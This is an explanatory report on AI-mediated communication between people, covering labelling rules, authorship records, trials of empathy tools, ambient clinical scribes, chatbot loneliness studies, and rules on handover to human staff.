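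On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how to comply with marking and labelling rules (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, systems already on the market had a later deadline for adding marks, 2 December 2026, which has just passed.

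China gives platforms a larger role. They must check the metadata of each uploaded file for a mark. If a platform finds one, it labels the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares the use of AI, it labels the post as possibly generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being generated. Readers learn more about the evidence from these three levels than from a simple "AI" label, but the label still depends on what the platform can detect.

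California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and sound. From 2028, it will also require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signed records of real recordings. People who can verify genuine footage depend less on detecting fakes.

These general rules wouldn't normally require a European doctor to label her reply, because she sends it to one patient and doesn't publish it. Since 2025, a separate California law has required clinics to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person in AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. But doctors often miss errors in drafts, so an unlabelled message may be less thoroughly checked than the patient assumes.

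### Records of joint authorship

A label such as "AI-generated" is often too crude for text that a person and a model wrote together, and a record of the writing process can be more precise. Grammarly's Authorship feature, for example, tracks which parts of a document the writer typed, pasted from elsewhere or generated with AI.

Md Naimul Hoque and colleagues built *HaLLMark* (2024), a research tool that stores a writer's exchanges with a language model and highlights the passages that came from the model. In a study of thirteen creative writers, the record helped them keep a sense of control and be open about their use of AI. The study was small, and the writers had no reason to hide their use of AI. A student who wanted to hide it could write in another program.

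Counting words also misses where ideas came from. If a model suggests ibuprofen and the doctor writes every sentence herself, a log of her typing credits her with 100% of the text. The log would show the source of the recommendation only if it included her exchange with the model. *From Outcomes to Experience* warns that when AI summarises meetings and merges proposals in design teams, it can become unclear who contributed what. The paper proposes provenance as a design principle but offers no data on how well this works.

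Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers for *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025). Participants based credit on the type and size of a contribution and on who had taken the initiative. They consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for the same contribution, but still considered it important to disclose the AI's involvement.

People may not disclose an AI's role in their own writing. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had people produce postcards with the help of a language model. Participants often didn't feel that they owned the generated text, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author. They were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed was a person. A log could correct such omissions, but it would also make public a drafting process that writers have been able to keep private.

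For its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires a video with each submission in which an author explains the work. This new approach doesn't depend on tracing where the words came from. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list contained 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at each of the two previous editions, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

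A log could show that an author typed a proof, but not that she understood it. A video of her explaining the proof would be better evidence, although she could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and reviewers couldn't ask her questions.

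## Interfaces that keep people in contact with each other

An AI system can assist a person who is communicating with someone else, come between the two, or replace one of them. For example, software that reminds a doctor to ask a patient about a fever assists her, because she still writes to the patient herself. Software that drafts her reply comes between them, because the patient reads sentences a model composed. A chatbot that answers patients without her replaces her.

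Whether an interface keeps people in contact depends on whether those who would have dealt with each other without the software still do. If a doctor whose patient has died asks a model whether her condolence note sounds cold, the family still hears from her. If the model writes the note from the patient's chart and she signs it, the family reads the model's text, which need not include anything she remembers about the patient. If the hospital's system automatically sends a note after every death, no person has written to the family.

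An AI-generated meeting summary helps someone who attended remember what the group decided. But a colleague who skipped the meeting because there would be a summary hears from the others only through the software. The others also miss her contribution, since they couldn't ask her questions and she couldn't object before they decided.

A support bot on a clinic's website takes the place of a receptionist. If the only link to staff is at the bottom of the fourth help page, the clinic can truthfully say that patients can reach a person, but patients who never find the link are left with only the bot.

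None of the positions is good or bad in itself. A bot that gives the opening hours at midnight does not replace anyone, and a doctor supported by excellent software may still be curt with patients.

### Helping the person who speaks

TalkLife is an online platform where people with mental health problems, most of them untrained, support each other. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces HAILEY, a tool that suggests changes to a supporter's reply. For example, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter can accept a suggestion with one click, rewrite it or ignore it.

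Three hundred TalkLife supporters received some basic training in empathy, then each answered ten existing posts. Of these supporters, 139 chosen at random had access to HAILEY. Other TalkLife users compared the replies and judged those written with HAILEY more empathic in 47% of comparisons, those written without it more empathic in 37%, and the two equal in the rest. A classifier that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave averages of 1.48 without HAILEY and 1.77 with it, an increase of about 20%. The human comparison is probably the better evidence, because a classifier may give stock phrases high scores.

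| Average empathy score (0 to 6) | Without HAILEY | With HAILEY |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who found replying hard | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Supporters who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

HAILEY almost closed the gap between the two groups. But supporters reported how hard the task was only after finishing it, so having the software may have affected their answers. For safety, the researchers also kept the replies off the platform, so nobody in distress received one.

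HAILEY is close to the border between the first two positions, since one click puts a model's sentence into a person's message. But the supporter still writes first, and among the users whose habits the researchers could classify, under 3% used HAILEY for every post and 22% never consulted it.

*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) measures what students gain when software suggests to their human tutors what to write next in a live session. The randomised trial, as first reported, involved 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. Students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutor had access to the software. With lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. Tutors with the software more often used strategies that help students understand, such as asking a guiding question instead of giving the answer. In interviews, some tutors complained that the software's language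 didn't suit the student's grade level.

In both trials, the less skilled helpers gained the most. A doctor who already writes warmly may get little from such a tool. Neither trial tested whether people keep the skill after they stop using the tool.

### Note-taking in the consulting room

An ambient scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinic note. Hospitals hope doctors will then look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

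Three randomised trials have tested the idea. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in Los Angeles in which 238 physicians either got one of two scribes or worked as usual. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians received a scribe in three waves. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians try two scribes in turn. The Wisconsin burnout figure below comes from the review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*.

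| Trial | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Nabla | 9.5% less than usual care | Exhaustion 0.23 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4, possibly by chance |
| Los Angeles, DAX Copilot | 1.7% less, possibly by chance | Exhaustion 0.32 points lower on the same scale |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 0.44 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Duke, two scribes | About 3 minutes a day less with one than the other | Lower with both than before, with no meaningful difference between them |

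The Los Angeles physicians used their scribe in only about a third of visits. If all the time Nabla saved came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, notes for those visits took about a third less time (9.5 / 29.5 ≈ 0.32). The burnout results are harder to interpret. Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who volunteered to try one may have expected to feel better. The Duke trial also had no group without a scribe, so it can't show how much of the improvement the software caused. Work outside scheduled hours hardly changed there. In Wisconsin it fell by about 11 minutes a day after the researchers removed extreme values, but that fall could be due to chance, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* notes that professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

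Observational data point to savings of a similar size. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that, in a study at five US hospitals, scribe users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and saw one more patient every two weeks. However, the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of the evidence about time as low.

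The evidence is weaker on the more important question of whether patients get more attention. In Wisconsin, patients described clinicians as more present and their explanations as clearer, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part in the interviews. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. They reported paying more focused attention to patients, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but the study had no comparison group. A better test would use patients' own ratings from a randomised trial. The ISRCTN trial registry entry *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* sets out such an analysis for the Los Angeles trial.

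Scribes also make mistakes. Physicians in Los Angeles reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The Wisconsin team had 7,966 notes scored for quality, and accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5. A few notes can still be dangerous when the average is that high, and doctors often miss errors in drafts. But the doctor was in the room, so she can compare the scribe's note with what she remembers if she reads it soon.

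The Wisconsin health system has since given the software to 556 clinicians. Over the same period, the number using virtual scribes, who are usually people listening in remotely, fell from 250 to 35. Patients still deal with the doctor, while the software works in the background in place of the scribe.

### When a model writes part of the conversation

Jeff Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy introduced the term "AI-mediated communication" in a 2020 paper of that name. They define it as communication between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. The term covers more than the middle position, since it also includes HAILEY's suggestions. Hancock and colleagues distinguish these systems partly by how much they change a message, how independently they act and what goal they serve. A system that drafts a doctor's reply to a patient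 writes nearly all of the message but can't send it without the doctor, whereas a translation app may send each sentence automatically.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy question by text message. In some pairs, one or both people could send short suggested replies with a tap. The suggestions made conversations faster and their language more positive. People whose partner used more suggested replies rated that partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

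Suspicion had the opposite effect. The more someone believed their partner was using suggested replies, the less cooperative they considered that partner, whether or not the partner was using them. The researchers controlled who had access to suggestions but not who became suspicious, so the result may partly reflect people deciding that replies are automatic because they find a partner cold.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told them that the reply came from a person or from an AI, regardless of which had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human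 ones, apparently because the AI offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI.

A simple calculation shows how the gain and the loss combine. Let g be what better wording adds to how heard a patient feels, d what she loses if she thinks a model wrote the message, and s the chance that she thinks so. The net effect of using the draft is

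g − sd

With invented values of g = 0.3 and d = 0.6, the draft helps only if fewer than half of patients suspect it. If patients can't tell which messages a model wrote, s might be 0.4 for every message. A doctor who uses drafts would still gain 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, but a colleague who writes every word himself would lose 0.24. As drafting software becomes common, some of the harm therefore falls on people who don't use it.

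Hiding the use of AI keeps s low for a while, but a patient who finds out later may doubt earlier messages too. It is more honest to include something only the doctor could know. Before showing a draft, the interface could ask her for one sentence about the patient, perhaps about the walking holiday he mentioned, and build the reply around it. Physicians in one trial described earlier did the reverse and kept the model's pleasantries, so the kind words in their messages came from the model.

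### When people stop asking each other

Colleagues and classmates often get to know each other by asking for help. Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at North American universities about how this had changed. Students often answered a classmate's question by sending them to an AI system. Some reported feeling isolated and less motivated as the groups they relied on for support broke down. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and the students who felt isolated may have had other reasons.

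Engineers at Anthropic gave similar accounts in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which is based on a survey of 132 employees and interviews with 53. They now went to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One employee asked more questions than before but sent 80% to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often. Others saw no change in how their team worked together, and some liked not having to bother anyone.

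A model can answer a question as well as a colleague would, but nobody else then learns that the person asking was unsure. When a junior doctor asks a senior doctor whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the senior doctor learns what the junior one doesn't know yet, and may mention a patient who bled after taking both.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether everyday use of AI reduces contact between people. The trial's participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mainly for productivity. A random half gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices.

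Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also interacted with more people in person, and their working time didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. In written answers, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives, while about 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, a participant might ask a relative for a recipe or brainstorm with a colleague.

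This is better evidence than the interviews, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the others only $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. People who had used ChatGPT for more months benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more minutes a day didn't, which fits poorly with the idea that time with AI displaces time with people.

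### Chatbots and loneliness

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers stress that the survey can't show why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have human friends.

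Many people cite an experiment by MIT and OpenAI as proof that chatbots cause loneliness. The study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It varied whether they typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness. They also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

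However, the participants chose how much time to spend, so this is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. Someone whose partner moved out in week two might talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising, and the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out causes such as holidays. Random assignment does support the narrower result that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, although the analysis adjusted for time spent, which the assignment itself had affected.

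Trials with a comparison group mostly find that chatbots have little effect on loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 participants either chat with the companion Replika or play word games. After 21 days, it found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

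In another trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The researchers suspect that people also need the chance to care for someone else, which a better-worded chatbot wouldn't give them.

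The argument for companion chatbots is that they could help people who have nobody to text. Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, and the researchers think a chatbot might help people who are more isolated, such as some elderly adults. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, but on most days people who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than that group. The benefit may therefore be real but short-lived.

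A chatbot may matter a great deal to a few users. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, and 30 students reported that Replika had kept them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people the chatbot had failed may have stopped using it before the survey. Still, a trial that compares a chatbot with a friendly classmate has little relevance to someone who has no one to call at night.

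A companion chatbot can help some users and not others, depending on what it replaces, and a designer can influence that. The chatbot could suggest calling a friend the user has just mentioned, or help write the first message to that friend. A company that earns more when people chat longer has a reason not to build these features.

### Handing over to a person

A bot that answers in place of a person can still connect users to one. A clinic that uses such a bot has to decide when the bot should hand over a conversation, what information to pass on and who will respond.

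A handover to a person can start with a request from the patient, a dangerous topic such as chest pain, repeated failure to solve the problem, or a low confidence score for the answer. The patient's request alone should always be enough, because the other triggers depend on the software detecting cases it can't handle. A patient who writes "this isn't helping" has noticed a problem that the confidence score may not reflect.

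When a chatbot hands a patient over to a nurse, she needs his own words, what the bot has told him, and what remains unsolved. Otherwise he has to start again, and she may not know, for example, that the bot has recommended ibuprofen. A summary saves her time but can omit the detail that worried him, so she should also have the full conversation.

The person who takes over from a bot needs the authority to solve the problem. A receptionist who can only read out the bot's answer offers little more help than the bot. If nobody is available, the bot can say when someone will reply and offer to arrange a call. If someone reports chest pain at night, the bot should immediately give the emergency number instead of offering a place in a queue.

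Many companies judge support bots by their containment rate, the share of conversations that end without involving staff. The invented figures below show how this rate changes when a clinic hides the link to staff.

| Out of 1,000 conversations | Link easy to find | Link hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| The patient reaches staff | 400 | 150 |
| The patient gives up | 100 | 350 |
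| Containment rate | 60% | 85% |

The rate is 25 points higher in the second column, even though the bot is no better, because it counts patients who gave up as successes. The clinic would do better to count solved problems and ask a sample of patients a week later whether they still needed help.

In early 2024, the payment company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. But in May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting people so customers could always speak to a human. Klarna's figures covered the whole service, so they don't show how well handovers to human agents worked.

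Companies can also have staff talk to customers while AI suggests replies to the staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced software of this kind. Agents with the software solved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. Customers were politer to them and asked for a manager less often. The employer didn't introduce the software at random, so these differences may not all be due to it. Requests for a manager are still a useful sign of whether customers feel they have reached someone who can help.

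### A right to a human

European privacy law lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. Newer rules also cover conversations that don't involve a decision.

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which applies from June 2026, lets consumers who buy financial services online ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 bill, would make companies disclose the use of AI in customer service and transfer callers to a person in the country on request.

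California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The procedure depends on the software recognising such messages, so users who hide their distress from the chatbot get no referral.

Giving customers a right to speak to a person costs money, because companies must employ people to answer. It may also lengthen the wait for those who most need a person, if others use it for questions a bot could answer. Without rules on waiting times, a company can comply by offering a person who answers after fifty minutes. Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025 with a year for companies to adapt, requires large companies to let callers speak to a person and to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average.
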